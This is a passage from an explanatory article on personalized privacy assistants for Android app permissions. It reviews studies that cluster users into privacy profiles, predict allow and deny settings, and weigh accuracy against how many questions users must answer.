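# Personalized privacy assistants: software that learns and applies people's data-sharing preferences

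## App permissions and the idea of a privacy assistant

A personalized privacy assistant is software that predicts a person's privacy choices and recommends or makes them. Researchers, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, developed the idea between about 2013 and 2020, working mainly on Android app permissions. Since 2025, others have applied it to AI agents, programs that hold a user's data while acting for that user.

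A permission is a setting that allows or denies an app access to one kind of data or function, such as location, contacts or the camera. Each permission is easy to set, but managing them is difficult because there are so many and people usually know little when the phone prompts them to decide.

### How phones ask

Up to version 5.1, Android showed users a list of all the permissions an app requested when they installed it. They could accept the whole list or go without the app. Few people read the list and fewer understood it, according to earlier research reviewed in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017). The timing was also bad, because users had not yet seen the app do anything that might explain the request.

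Android 6.0 replaced the list with ask on first use, which Apple's iOS also adopted. The phone asks once, when an app first wants a kind of data, and applies the answer from then on. The change spread slowly, and in November 2016 only about 24% of Android users had version 6.0 or later. Android 10 added a middle answer, according to the Android Open Source Project, so users can allow access always, allow it only while the app is in use, or deny it. They can change their answers at any time in the phone's settings. Some kinds of access still use installation-time permissions, which the system grants automatically, according to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*.

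Apps request data too often for a phone to ask its owner about every request. In the field study by Wijesekera and colleagues, apps used sensitive permissions about once every six seconds. The phone therefore asks only once and applies the answer to a very large number of later accesses. In that study, the answer matched what participants wanted about 84% of the time.

The usual explanation for the pattern in these errors is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a data flow is appropriate when it fits the norms of its setting. For phones, the relevant factors are the circumstances of the request, the role the app is playing at that moment, and the type of data. A driver expects a map app to read their location during a trip, but probably doesn't expect it to do so at midnight to help an advertiser, even though the driver gave one permission that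 covers both.

### A hundred decisions

*The Best of Both Worlds* (Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 2020) takes 36 as a common number of apps on an Android phone. If each app requests three permissions, the owner has 108 decisions to make. If the owner could also decide separately for each use of the data, such as running the app's main function or targeting advertising, three purposes per permission would raise the number to 324. Most people leave many of these settings alone, and many are surprised or uncomfortable when shown what they have allowed.

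A single default would not suit everybody, because people feel differently about what apps collect. *Systematic Review on Privacy Categorization* (Inverardi, Migliarini and Palmiero, 2023) traces attempts to sort people by their privacy attitudes back to Alan Westin, an American law professor and survey consultant. In 2002, Westin put about 25% of the US public in a group that values privacy very highly and about 20% in a group that sees little to worry about. The remaining 55% weigh each case. These groups reflect attitudes reported in surveys, which are a poor guide to what people do with their devices.

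Settings from actual phones give a more mixed picture. In *To Deny, or Not to Deny*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues (2016) collected 3,559 of them from 84 Android users. These users always let photography apps use the camera and never let book and reference apps see their contacts. Other pairings of an app category with a permission were less clear-cut. Among pairings for which at least three people had a setting, about half (51%) had at least 80% of people choosing the same one. In the rest, people differed much more. A single default could therefore suit most people in about half the pairings, but it would be wrong for many people in the other half. Of the 84 users, 78 were men, the median age was 23, and all had "rooted" phones, which give the owner control over protected parts of the system. A more varied group might well have agreed less.

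### From location sharing to app permissions

The idea of learning people's preferences, instead of making them spell out all of them, came from research on location sharing. Around 2009 to 2011, phones had made it easy to share one's location with other people. Small studies, with about 30 participants each, found that willingness to share varied with the time of day, the day of the week, the place and the person looking. Rules covering all this were tedious to write, so researchers used clustering, a family of methods that group similar cases, to find a few ready-made policies that new users could choose from.

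In 2013, *Privacy Manipulation and Acclimation in a Location Sharing Application*, by Wilson, Cranshaw and colleagues, built on the same observation that a small number of profiles can represent the main features of people's preferences. It found that the profiles affected people's later decisions and how satisfied they were. This slightly complicates the idea that an assistant can simply learn preferences people already have. By then the research had moved on to app permissions, a shift that the Usable Privacy Policy Project's lecture slides, *SOUPS Tutorial Session III*, date to 2011.

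An assistant for app permissions starts from other people's choices. Liu and colleagues built theirs by representing the choices of each of 84 users as a three-way table of app category, permission and purpose. Each cell held a number from −1 (always deny) to 1 (always allow). Nobody has every sort of app, so a statistical method estimated the empty cells from the pattern of the filled ones. Clustering then sorted the users into seven groups with similar preferences, and each group's typical allow and deny choices formed a privacy profile.

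To assign a new user to one of these profiles, the assistant asks at most five yes-or-no questions. At each step, a decision tree picks the question whose answer would narrow down the profile the most, skipping kinds of app that the user doesn't have. A classifier (a program that has learned from examples to sort cases) then uses the profile, the app's category, the permission and its likely purpose to predict whether the user would allow or deny the permission. The assistant shows the user a list of permissions it recommends denying, and the user can accept all, some or none of these recommendations.

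Wijesekera and colleagues don't group users. They give their model the user's own earlier answers, which works best once the person has been using the phone for a while. The model also attaches a confidence score to each prediction, and if the score falls below a confidence threshold, the phone prompts the user instead of deciding. Smullen and colleagues similarly use the level of agreement within a profile. If at least 80% of the group would make the same choice, the assistant recommends it. Otherwise, the user gets an ordinary prompt.

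A stricter threshold means fewer mistakes and more questions. Researchers call the number of questions or prompts a person must answer "user burden." Smullen and colleagues divide it into two parts. The user first answers a few questions, once, to be placed in a profile. After that, the user gets one prompt for every case in which the profile's members disagree too much, and these prompts keep adding up as the user installs more apps.

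The larger goal is an assistant that does most of this without being told. The Personalized Privacy Assistant Project at Carnegie Mellon describes agents that would keep learning a user's preferences, configure many settings semi-automatically, ask the user about uncertain cases, and occasionally prompt them to reconsider an earlier decision. The last task fits poorly with the others, because an assistant that has learned to copy a user's decisions has no obvious way to identify which of them were mistakes.

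### Accuracy, acceptance and endorsement

A hypothetical user, Marta, installed a flashlight app years ago on a phone that still asked users to approve all of an app's permissions at once. The app has had access to her location ever since, and she has never noticed.

Prediction accuracy is the share of predictions that match the choice a person made or stated. An assistant trained on many phones like Marta's will predict that she allows her flashlight app to see her location. Her phone is set to "allow", so the prediction counts as correct, but it serves her badly because that setting was an oversight.

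How much this matters depends on what each study took as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues used the settings on people's phones after a week of daily privacy nudges, which are messages that tell users what their apps have collected and invite them to review their settings. Smullen and colleagues used survey answers about apps shown on a mock app store page. Wijesekera and colleagues used people's replies to prompts, shown at most once a day, about a request that an app had just made. An accuracy of 85% would therefore mean something different in each study.

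In their study, Smullen and colleagues count every case in which the assistant asks the user as correct, because they assume that people answer prompts accurately. An assistant that asked Marta about all 108 of her settings would therefore score 100% and save her no work. The researchers acknowledge this and, for that reason, report user burden alongside accuracy.

Acceptance rate is the share of an assistant's recommendations that users adopt. If the assistant suggests that Marta leave her settings as they are, and she taps "OK" on her way out of the door, that counts as an acceptance. In *Follow My Recommendations*, the final version of the 2016 study by Liu, Andersen and colleagues, 72 people used an assistant on their own phones and accepted 78.7% of its recommendations. People can accept a recommendation because it fits what they want, because they trust the software, or because they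 want to dismiss the screen.

An endorsed choice is one that a person still stands by after learning what it does and having a chance to change it. Suppose Marta learns that her flashlight app has read her location several hundred times this week and that an advertising company receives it, and she is shown the setting that controls this access. If she turns it off, her earlier "allow" was never an endorsed choice. An assistant that had predicted "deny" would have been counted as wrong when compared with her old setting, even though it gave her what she wanted.

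Endorsement is harder to measure than the other two because someone has to inform the user first. A partial substitute is the reversal rate, the share of adopted settings that users later change back. In the final study by Liu and colleagues, participants changed only 5.1% of the settings they had adopted on the assistant's advice, even though daily nudges invited them to look again. Without the nudges, a low reversal rate would be little evidence of endorsement, since Marta never reversed her flashlight setting either.

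### Base rates, precision and recall

Even when the recorded choices are the right ones to match, high accuracy can mean little. Of the 3,559 settings that Liu and colleagues collected for their draft, 2,888 (81%) were "allow", so a program that always answers "allow" is 81% accurate on those data without any information about the users. An assistant has to beat this base rate, the share of the more common answer, before its accuracy is evidence that it can predict a user's preferences.

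The base rate also depends on what people are asked. When Wijesekera and colleagues asked participants about 4,224 individual requests, they wanted to deny 60% of them. The program that always allows would therefore be right 40% of the time, and one that always denies 60%. Part of the gap between this study and the one by Liu and colleagues probably comes from Android's default. The phones in Liu's study allowed access until the user stepped in, so a setting that its owner had never touched could count as an "allow". The two studies also covered different people and different kinds of data.

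Other scores are harder to inflate in this way. Suppose Marta goes through all 108 of her settings with full information, and decides that she wants 88 allowed and 20 denied. The flashlight's access to her location is among the 20. Precision is the share of the assistant's proposed denials that she wants. Recall is the share of the denials she wants that the assistant finds. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes out low if either of them is low. Three imaginary assistants would do as follows:

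| Assistant | Denials proposed | Of these, wanted | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always allows | 0 | 0 | 81% | undefined | 0% | 0% |
| Cautious | 4 | 4 | 85% | 100% | 20% | 33% |
| Active | 25 | 15 | 86% | 60% | 75% | 67% |

The cautious and the active assistant have nearly the same accuracy, but the cautious one leaves 16 unwanted permissions in place, while the active one leaves 5 but blocks 10 that Marta wanted to allow. Wijesekera and colleagues call a wrong "allow" a privacy violation and a wrong "deny" a functionality loss. The F1 score doesn't show which is worse. Marta may never find out about a privacy violation, but she will notice a functionality loss, because something on her phone stops working, and she can then fix it.

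An F1 score also depends on which answer is the target, which in the table is "deny". With "allow" as the target, the program that always allows would have a precision of 81% and a recall of 100% on the settings in the draft by Liu and colleagues, for an F1 score of almost 90%. The classifier in that draft reached an F1 score of 90.02% with privacy profiles and 74.24% without them. The 90.02% is a strong result for an assistant that asks five questions if the target was "deny", but it is barely better than always allowing if the target was "allow".

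## Predicting the settings of 239,000 Android users

The first large test of whether software can predict permission settings used logs from LBE Privacy Guard, a security app popular in mainland China. LBE gave owners of rooted phones a separate switch for each permission, while standard Android still made users accept all the permissions an app requested. In *Reconciling Mobile App Privacy and Usability on Smartphones*, Liu, Lin and Sadeh (2013) analyzed the settings of 4.8 million LBE users without speaking to any of them. Bin Liu, the first author, later led the 2016 study of 84 Android users.

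### The LBE Privacy Guard logs

LBE controlled 12 permissions, including location, contacts, call logs, text messages, the phone's ID and the use of Wi-Fi and 3G networks. For each permission that an app requested, the user could choose "allow", "deny" or "ask". With "ask", a window with a 20-second countdown popped up whenever the app tried to use the permission. If the user didn't answer in time, LBE denied the request. Users could also tick a box to make their answer permanent.

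Settings that the user had never changed had the label "default". LBE treated these as "allow" for Wi-Fi, 3G and the phone's ID, and for every permission of apps on its trusted list, which contained system apps and apps from LBE's partners. It treated all other default settings as "ask".

The logs ran from May 1 to May 10, 2013, and covered 4,807,884 users and 501,387 apps. Many of these users had probably accepted the defaults without thinking about them, and some had phones on which LBE could not work properly. Liu and colleagues therefore kept only users who had at least 20 apps that requested permissions and who had manually set at least one permission to "deny" or "ask". They also kept only apps that were on Google Play and had at least 10 users in the data.

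This left 239,402 users, or 5% of the original number, and 12,119 apps. The researchers then dropped the "ask" settings because they wanted to reduce how many questions people have to answer. The remaining 14.5 million records, all "allow" or "deny", average about 60 per user.

Before predicting anything, Liu and colleagues measured how much users agreed on the setting for each pair of app and permission, such as Angry Birds and location. In 51.4% of the pairs with at least five users, at least 80% of users chose the same setting. This is almost the same as the 51% in the 2016 study, which grouped apps by category and had a tiny fraction of the users. People agreed somewhat more about the 100 most popular apps, where 63.9% of the pairs reached 80% agreement.

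Two users picked at random had only about three apps in common. An assistant therefore can't just copy a similar person's settings, because that person won't have settings for most of the user's apps.

### From a few known settings to the rest

Liu and colleagues used a linear classifier, which gives each feature of a case a weight, adds up the weights, and predicts "allow" if the total is positive and "deny" if it is negative. The features were the user, the app and the permission. For example, a user who denies most requests would lower the total, while an app that nearly everyone trusts would raise it.

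To test the classifier, the researchers split the users at random into ten equal groups. They trained it on all the settings from nine groups, plus the settings for a random 20% of each tenth-group user's apps, or about four apps per user. The classifier then predicted the settings for the other 80%. They repeated this with each group as the test group. This simulates a user who has set up a few apps by hand and then installs more.

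With only the user, the app and the permission to go on, the classifier matched 85.03% of the settings. Liu and colleagues then gave it 12 more numbers for each user, one for each permission:

score = (a − r) / (a + r)

Here a is the number of times the user allowed that permission and r is the number of times they denied it. Someone who let three apps see their contacts and refused one would have a score of (3 − 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5 for contacts. A score of 1 means the user always allowed the permission, and −1 means they always denied it. A permission with no recorded decisions gets a 0, the same score as an even split.

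These scores raised accuracy to 87.8%, eliminating almost a fifth of the errors, even though a test user's score for a permission could be based on only a handful of decisions.

A record of which apps each user had refused was less useful for prediction than knowing, for example, that the user rarely allowed location. Liu and colleagues built a table with a row for every user and a column for every pair of app and permission. Since a typical user had a little over 20 of the 12,000 apps, almost all the cells were empty. They compressed the table with singular value decomposition, which replaces a large table with a small number of underlying patterns, in this case 100. Adding the compressed table lowered accuracy, whether it covered the 200 most popular apps or the top 1,000. They suspected that they had still included too many apps that few users shared.

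The 87.8% accuracy is hard to judge because Liu and colleagues do not report how many of the 14.5 million settings were "allow". If the share was 81%, as in the 2016 data, the classifier made about a third fewer errors than a program that always predicts "allow". If "allow" and "deny" were about equally common, the result would be much more impressive.

Prediction was also easier in this test because every app had at least 10 users, so other people's settings for the same app were usually available. For a newly released app, an assistant would have to guess from the permission and the user's general habits.

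### Asking about the least certain decisions

A classifier can also estimate how likely each answer is. Liu and colleagues defined its confidence as the difference between the probabilities of "allow" and "deny". A split of 95% and 5% gives a confidence of 0.90, while 55% and 45% gives only 0.10. The system asks the user whenever the confidence falls below a threshold.

Liu and colleagues consider a user who has 20 apps with three permissions each, or 60 decisions in all. The system already has the settings for four apps, leaving 48 decisions to predict. At 87.8% accuracy, it gets about 6 wrong. If the user answers the 10% with the least certain predictions, or about 5 questions, accuracy rises to 91.8%, leaving about 4 errors. With about 10 questions, accuracy exceeds 94%. Sadeh's lecture slides, *Mobile App Privacy* (2014), give the same accuracies but with 6 and about 12 questions, apparently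 because they calculate the number of questions from all 60 decisions instead of the remaining 48.

Part of this improvement is automatic, because Liu and colleagues count every answer from the user as correct by definition. After 5 questions, the system still decides 43 cases by itself and gets about 4 of them wrong, so its accuracy on those is about 91%. If q is the share of decisions that the user makes, then:

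overall accuracy = q + (1 − q) × accuracy on the rest

With q at 10%, this gives 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.909 = 0.918. The same formula gives the accuracy the system would have had if it had picked its questions at random. The overall accuracies in the table come from Liu and colleagues, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Questions asked | Overall accuracy | Errors left | Accuracy on decisions not asked | Overall accuracy with random questions |
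|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.8% | about 6 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 91.8% | about 4 | 91% | 89% |
| 10 | over 94% | about 3 | 92% | 90% |

The confidence scores are useful, since five questions chosen by confidence prevent about two errors, while five random ones would prevent less than one. Still, the answers to about three of the five match what the classifier would have done anyway, and the next five questions prevent only one more error.

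The number of questions also understates the user's work, because the system starts with 12 settings the user has to choose for four apps. Counting those, the user makes 17 of the 60 decisions to reach 91.8% and 22, more than a third, to reach 94%. The 12 settings take no extra work if the user had already set up those apps. But most people never open the settings screen, so they would have to answer them as questions.

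Nor is it safe to assume that every answer is right. The classifier tends to be unsure where similar people disagree, and these may well be the cases in which users hesitate too. If just one of the five answers were a choice the user would later regret, it would cancel half the gain. (Another objection, from Wijesekera and colleagues, is that making 10% of decisions by hand would mean a prompt every three minutes, but that figure counts every request for data, whereas Liu and colleagues would ask only once for each setting.)

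### Sorting users into profiles

The classifier treats every user separately. Liu and colleagues also wanted to know how much they would lose by sorting people into a few privacy profiles, which are easier to explain and could give a new user reasonable settings right away.

The researchers described each user by the 12 permission scores and grouped the users with K-means, a standard clustering method that treats each user as a point in a 12-dimensional space. Once they choose the number of groups, K, the program places K centers in the space. It assigns every user to the nearest center, moves each center to the average position of its users, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Each final center is a profile of 12 numbers between −1 and 1 that shows how readily the group allows each permission.

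A few profiles captured much of the variation among users. The average variance of the scores fell from 0.511 with a single profile for everyone to 0.216 within groups with five profiles. With three to six profiles, one group always denied far more than the rest. With six, a second cautious group appeared, which differed sharply from the first over location.

Later research on other people found a similar spread. Brandão, Mendes and Vilela (2022), in *Prediction of Mobile App Privacy Preferences with User Profiles via Federated Learning*, studied 93 people in Portugal who had answered 65,261 permission prompts on their phones. When they divided these people into three groups, one denied most requests, another allowed almost everything, and the third gave mixed answers.

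To use a profile, the assistant has to determine who belongs in it. Liu and colleagues looked for the permissions that best set each profile apart, using a measure they call a discriminative score. For a given permission, they took the rate of "deny" decisions in one profile and subtracted the average rate in the other profiles. They did the same for "allow" and kept the larger result. In their example, people in one profile deny location 99% of the time, while those in the other two deny it 5% and 3% of the time. The other two average 4%, so the score is 95%. Asking users whether they let apps see their location would identify most people in the first profile.

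The best number of profiles depends on three things that pull in different directions:

- **Accuracy** rises with more profiles. To measure it, Liu and colleagues ran the prediction test again, but told the classifier only which profile a user belonged to, instead of which user it was.
- **Stability** falls with more profiles. The researchers repeated the clustering ten times, leaving out a different tenth of the users each time, and counted how many people stayed in the same profile.
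- **Readability** drops quickly beyond three profiles. The measure was the highest discriminative score in each profile, averaged over all the profiles.

Liu and colleagues combined accuracy, stability and readability into one score. They first adjusted accuracy for stability: for users who changed profiles, they used the accuracy that the classifier reached without profiles. They then combined the adjusted accuracy with readability using the F1 formula. Three profiles gave the best score, and their accuracy was already fairly close to that of the fully personal classifier.

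The researchers were cautious about this result because their readability measure was a formula and they had not shown the profiles to anyone. They also noted that people don't need to understand a profile if a few questions can place them in it, so they leaned towards using somewhat more than three profiles. The 2016 assistant took this approach, with seven profiles and at most five questions.

The reported accuracy of the profiles may also be too high. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they assigned test users to profiles using only the known 20% of their apps. If they used all of a person's settings, the settings the classifier was supposed to predict had already helped to choose the profile.

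Building profiles also creates a privacy risk, because someone has to collect many people's settings. LBE's logs recorded which apps were on each phone, and a list of apps can reveal a lot about the phone's owner. Brandão and colleagues showed that this risk can be partly avoided. In their system, a server finds the group centers without seeing anyone's individual choices, and the phones train the prediction model together while the data stay on each device. The model reached an F1 score of 0.9, about as good as one trained on data gathered in one place.

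### Personal settings or popular ones

Personalization improved accuracy on the LBE data. Liu and colleagues compared a classifier that used information about the user with one that was given only the app and the permission, so it had to make the same prediction for everyone. The second classifier, which tested a version of recommending whatever most users of an app have chosen, was less accurate.

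Agarwal and Hall (2013), in *ProtectMyPrivacy*, tried recommending popular settings on a large scale. Their app ran on jailbroken iPhones, whose owners have removed Apple's restrictions, and it could feed other apps false data, such as a made-up location. It recommended protecting a kind of data if at least 55% of another app's experienced users protected it, and allowing access if 45% or fewer did. It made no recommendation for percentages in between.

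Every user got the same advice about a given app. Users accepted 1,297,614 of 1,935,213 recommendations, or 67.1%. The acceptance rate was 78.7% in the 2016 trial of personalized recommendations, but the two rates can't be compared fairly because the phones, users and kinds of recommendation were different.

During one week in December 2012, Agarwal and Hall showed users about 10,000 recommendations and asked those who rejected one why. Users rejected about 25% of the recommendations based on all experienced users. They called only 2.9% of them incorrect, and in 7% of cases said they preferred to choose for themselves. Most of the other refusals came with no specific reason. Better predictions would reduce the incorrect recommendations and perhaps some of the unexplained refusals, but they wouldn't persuade people who want to choose for themselves. Agarwal and Hall considered personalizing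 the recommendations but thought it unclear whether more people would accept them.

The other half of users that week saw recommendations based only on "experts", the 1% or so of users who had made the most decisions about the most apps. This half accepted 73.8% of their recommendations, about the same as the 75% for the ordinary ones.

*Leveraging Personalization To Facilitate Privacy* (Minkus and Memon, 2014), a small study of Facebook settings, directly compared personalized recommendations with popular ones. Users of its website, MyPrivacy, answered seven questions about their age, ethnicity, concern for privacy and neuroticism. The site then found the 18 most similar people in an earlier survey, excluding anyone very dissatisfied with their own settings, and recommended the average of those 18 people's settings.

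Minkus and Memon randomly assigned 199 people to one of two versions. Both had the same questions and appearance, but one ignored the answers and recommended the most popular settings to everyone.

| Share of participants who | MyPrivacy (102 people) | Most popular settings (97 people) |
|---|---|---|
| found the settings appropriate for them | 84% | 73% |
| found the settings private | 70% | 56% |
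| were likely to use the settings | 59% | 47% |
| would prefer to choose settings with the tool | 62% | 48% |

MyPrivacy did better on every question, by 11 to 14 percentage points. But with groups this small, the margin of error on each difference is also about 11 to 14 points, so the advantage is likely but far from certain. The answers are also all opinions, and Minkus and Memon did not check whether anyone later changed their settings.

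Of the people who received identical recommendations, 73% found them appropriate for themselves, after answering questions that had no effect on what was recommended. People seem willing to accept any sensible suggestion that looks personal, which is a reason to be careful with acceptance rates in general.

MyPrivacy also relied on weak predictors. In the earlier survey, the strongest correlation was 0.27, between people's stated concern for privacy and how private their settings were. That accounts for about 7% of the variation between people. Neuroticism, which took up four of the seven questions, had a correlation of 0.09 and accounts for less than 1%. A person's earlier settings, which Liu and colleagues used, are probably a much better predictor than their personality.

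### Whose settings these were

Liu and colleagues had good reason to exclude people who had never changed their settings, but this made their sample unusual. Everyone in it had LBE on their phone and had restricted at least one app. The sample left out people who are happy to allow everything, and also the many who would like more privacy but never get around to changing their settings. An assistant would be most useful to this second group, but the study has no evidence about them.

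Other researchers have made similar criticisms. Brandão and colleagues call the data very biased because people with rooted phones are technically skilled, and Wijesekera and colleagues describe the users as highly privacy-conscious. Liu and colleagues accept that their users differ from the general public but expect that a small number of profiles would work for other people too. The three groups in Portugal give this some support, although the profiles and the number of people in each could be quite different elsewhere.

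It is also unclear how many of the 14.5 million settings users chose themselves. Users needed only one manual "deny" or "ask" to be included in the data, and they had about 60 settings on average. Liu and colleagues do not say whether they removed the settings that LBE had allowed by default. If those settings stayed in, the classifier partly learned LBE's own rule for Wi-Fi, 3G and trusted apps, which is easy to predict and is not evidence of what users prefer.

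During the ten days of logs, 159,011 of the 4.8 million users changed at least one setting, which is about 3.3% (the paper gives 3.4%). Only 2,978 switched a setting back and forth, and Liu and colleagues used the final setting in those cases. This is little evidence that people were content with their settings, because the period was short and users received no nudges.

An accuracy of 87.8% means that the classifier could reproduce most of the settings on these phones. The study can't show how many of those settings the users endorsed, because nobody informed them before they chose. It also has no acceptance rate, because nobody received a recommendation. Liu and colleagues wrote that experiments with people would be necessary. LBE had only one switch for each permission, so users couldn't choose different settings for different purposes.

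## Profiles that separate data use by purpose

An app may read a person's location to show nearby restaurants, to help an advertiser, or both. LBE users had to give one answer for all uses. Two later studies asked people about each purpose separately. This creates more settings but may make each one easier to predict.

*Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2014) grouped people by how comfortable they were with their data being used for different purposes. Jialiu Lin, the first author, had also worked on the LBE study and describes the research at greater length in a doctoral thesis, *Understanding and Capturing People's Mobile App Privacy Preferences* (2013).

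### Inferring the purpose from an app's code

Android's permissions didn't include the purpose of data use, so Lin and colleagues inferred it from the apps' code. Most apps include third-party libraries, ready-made code that shows ads, measures how people use the app, or lets users post to a social network. If an advertising library reads a user's location, the purpose is probably advertising. The researchers called the purpose "internal" when the developer's own code read the location.

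The researchers used a program called Androguard to turn finished apps back into readable code without running them. According to Sadeh, this worked for 89,903 apps, or 83% of those they tried. Most of the apps that failed had code that the developer had deliberately scrambled. The researchers then sorted the 400 most common libraries into nine types, including advertising, analytics, social networks, payment and game engines. The median app contained one library, but one app had 31, 22 of them for advertising.

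The table gives the share of apps using each permission for each purpose. Rows can add up to more than 100% because an app can use the same permission for several purposes.

| Permission | Internal use | Targeted ads | Analytics | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 17% | 73% | 26% | 6% |
| Phone state, including the phone's ID | 25% | 74% | 16% | 6% |
| Contacts | 52% | 46% | – | 3% |
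| Text messages | 63% | 39% | – | 1% |
| Microphone | 92% | 10% | – | – |

Sorting a few hundred libraries by hand is feasible and covers a lot of the data that apps collect. Spice (2017), in *To Improve Smartphone Privacy, Control Access to Third-Party Libraries*, reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon later found that just 30 libraries accounted for more than half of the accesses to sensitive data. They proposed letting users control libraries instead of apps.

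The method has limitations. Androguard finds code that could read the user's location but doesn't show whether that code ever runs. If a developer's own code collects location data and the company later sells the data, the method still classifies the purpose as internal.

One way to find out how an app will use data is to ask its developer. Apple's iOS requires developers to write an explanation for each permission prompt. But earlier research reviewed by Smullen and colleagues found that many of these explanations contained little useful information, yet users tended to allow requests that came with one. European privacy law also requires companies to name a purpose, but as of 2020, neither Android nor iOS let users allow one purpose and refuse another.

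### Comfort ratings for 837 apps

In June 2013, Lin and colleagues recruited 725 US smartphone users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Each task covered one app, one permission and one purpose, such as Angry Birds using precise location for targeted ads. Participants saw the app's icon, screenshots and description, then said whether they expected the app to use this data and rated how comfortable they were with it, from −2 to +2. The study used 837 of the 5,000 most popular free apps, and its final data contained 21,657 ratings.

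People's comfort with data use depended heavily on its purpose. They were comfortable with apps using their approximate location (+1.16 on average) or precise location (+0.90) for internal purposes. The average for precise location was +0.28 for social network libraries, and location averaged −0.29 for analytics libraries. Advertising libraries that read the user's contacts had the lowest rating, −0.97.

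Participants often disagreed widely. In a quarter of the combinations of permission and purpose, the variance was above 1.8, which means that ratings typically fell more than 1.3 points from the average on a scale from −2 to +2. People disagreed especially strongly about advertising libraries reading their contacts, even though this had the lowest average rating. Knowing the purpose therefore isn't enough to choose one default for everyone.

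### Conservatives, unconcerned, fence-sitters and advanced users

To look for groups of people with similar preferences, Lin dropped anyone with fewer than five ratings, which left 479 people. Each person became a row in a table with 77 columns, most of which represented a combination of permission and purpose. The average person had given 43.5 ratings, so at least 43% of the cells were empty. Lin filled each empty cell using the ratings of the ten most similar people who had a rating in that column.

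The next step was hierarchical clustering, which starts with every person in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups until only one remains. The merges form a tree, and cutting it at different heights gives different numbers of groups. Lin compared several ways of measuring similarity and of merging groups, using three scores for how compact and well separated the groups were. A version with four groups came first on two of the scores and second on the third.

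| Profile | Share of the 479 people | Typical preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 12% (57) | Uncomfortable with third-party libraries in general, and with some internal uses of contacts, text messages and the phone's ID |
| Unconcerned | 22% (107) | Comfortable with almost everything, whoever collects the data |
| Fence-sitters | 48% (229) | Comfortable with internal use, fine with social networks, close to neutral about ads and analytics |
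| Advanced users | 18% (86) | Mostly comfortable with internal use and social networks, dislike ads and analytics, but tolerate sharing approximate location |

The data don't fully support the profile names. Lin chose "advanced users" because this group's preferences looked more discerning, but nobody tested how much its members knew. They were somewhat older and better educated than the others. Lin also suspected that many fence-sitters had stopped paying attention to permission screens because they were so used to them. But a group's average can be near zero either because its members don't care or because they disagree with one another.

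The fence-sitters are a problem for an assistant because they make up nearly half the sample, and their profile doesn't clearly indicate their preferences about advertising and analytics, the purposes for which people most need help.

Lin used the mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and actual ratings, to estimate how much the profiles could improve predictions. With one average profile for everybody, the error was 0.68. It would fall to 0.44 if a single question perfectly separated the conservatives and advanced users from the rest, and to 0.32 if everyone were placed in the right group out of the four. The square roots of the first and last figures give typical errors of about 0.8 and 0.6 points on the five-point scale.

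This is a best case, because Lin had not tested any questions for assigning people to profiles. Part of the improvement is also automatic if the test uses the same people who formed the groups, since clustering puts people with similar ratings together. Lin did test gender, age and education as a substitute for such questions, but they predicted people's profiles no better than calling everyone a fence-sitter, which would be right 48% of the time.

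A person's rating also doesn't determine which setting they would choose. Someone who rates analytics −0.3 might still allow it if the alternative were losing the app.

### The purpose people assume

In the second study, by Smullen, Feng and colleagues, 994 Android users in the US made decisions instead of giving ratings. They were also recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each saw the Google Play pages of six apps drawn from a pool of 108, half of them with more than 5 million downloads and half less popular.

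For each app, participants first said whether they would let it access their calendar, location and contacts, with no purpose mentioned. They then answered again for three types of purpose: running the app's basic functions, advertising or general data analysis, and unspecified purposes. That made 12 answers per app, or about 71,600 in total.

Smullen and colleagues found that answers to questions that mentioned no purpose did not differ measurably from answers about basic functions, but did differ from answers about advertising and about unspecified purposes. They suggest that people who see an ordinary prompt assume the app needs the data to work. If this is right, ask on first use has a serious flaw, because a person who taps "allow" may be agreeing only to what the app needs, while the phone also lets advertising libraries use the data. In Lin's sample, 73% of the apps that used location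 did so for targeted ads.

However, the statistical test behind this result is weak. Smullen and colleagues fitted one model to the answers given when no purpose was stated and another to the answers for each purpose, then compared how well the models fitted. Such a test should compare a simpler and a more complex model of the same answers. These models were equally complex and described different answers, so the test can't show whether two sets of answers differ. The share of people who first allowed access and then refused it for advertising would be more useful, but the paper doesn't report it.

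The order of the questions may also have exaggerated the effect. Everyone first answered questions that didn't state a purpose for the data use. The survey then told them that the next questions were different and asked them to think carefully. Some participants may have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it.

Other evidence supports the conclusion that purpose matters. Lin's participants rated each purpose in a separate task, and their comfort still varied widely. In *Managing Personal Privacy*, a four-week study of 34 people who answered questions on their phones, participants shared the most when they had no information about purpose or data access and the least when they had both. They also shared less when they saw only the purpose than when they saw only the app's name.

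The two main studies use "internal" differently, though. Lin and colleagues meant that the developer's own code used the data, while Smullen and colleagues told participants that the app needed the data for its basic functions. A flashlight app whose own code records the user's location would be internal in the first sense but not the second. If an assistant learned preferences from answers like those in the second study but inferred purposes as in the first, it would therefore allow some data collection that people had never agreed to.

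### Recommending only where a group agrees

Smullen and colleagues also used hierarchical clustering, but they grouped people by personal characteristics and app use as well as privacy choices. They first tested 16 facts about the participants and their app use, and kept the eight that best predicted the participants' answers, including age, education, marital status, city size and number of apps used. The clustering combined these eight with how often each person allowed each permission for each category of app.

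Each group's combined answers became a profile. For each combination of app category, permission and purpose, the assistant recommends an answer only if at least 80% of the group chose it.

The assistant again uses a decision tree to place a new user in a group, but it can ask about the user, such as their age, as well as about apps. This took 2 to 6 questions on average when profiles separated data use by purpose, and about 3 to 7 when they didn't.

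User burden is the sum of these questions and the later prompts:

E = profile + ask

Here, "profile" is the number of questions needed to assign the user to a profile, and "ask" is the number of prompts where the assistant has no recommendation.

Separating purposes can reduce the number of prompts even though it adds settings. Suppose a profile has ten members, and six of them would let travel apps see their location. The group is too divided for the assistant to recommend an answer, so it prompts the user. When asked about each purpose separately, nine of the ten allow location for finding a route and nine refuse it for advertising, so the assistant can recommend an answer for both. The group had seemed divided because its members were imagining different purposes.

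Smullen and colleagues tested every even number of profiles from 2 to 40. They built the profiles from 90% of the participants, tested them on the other 10%, and repeated this ten times. They then estimated the results for a user with 36 apps:

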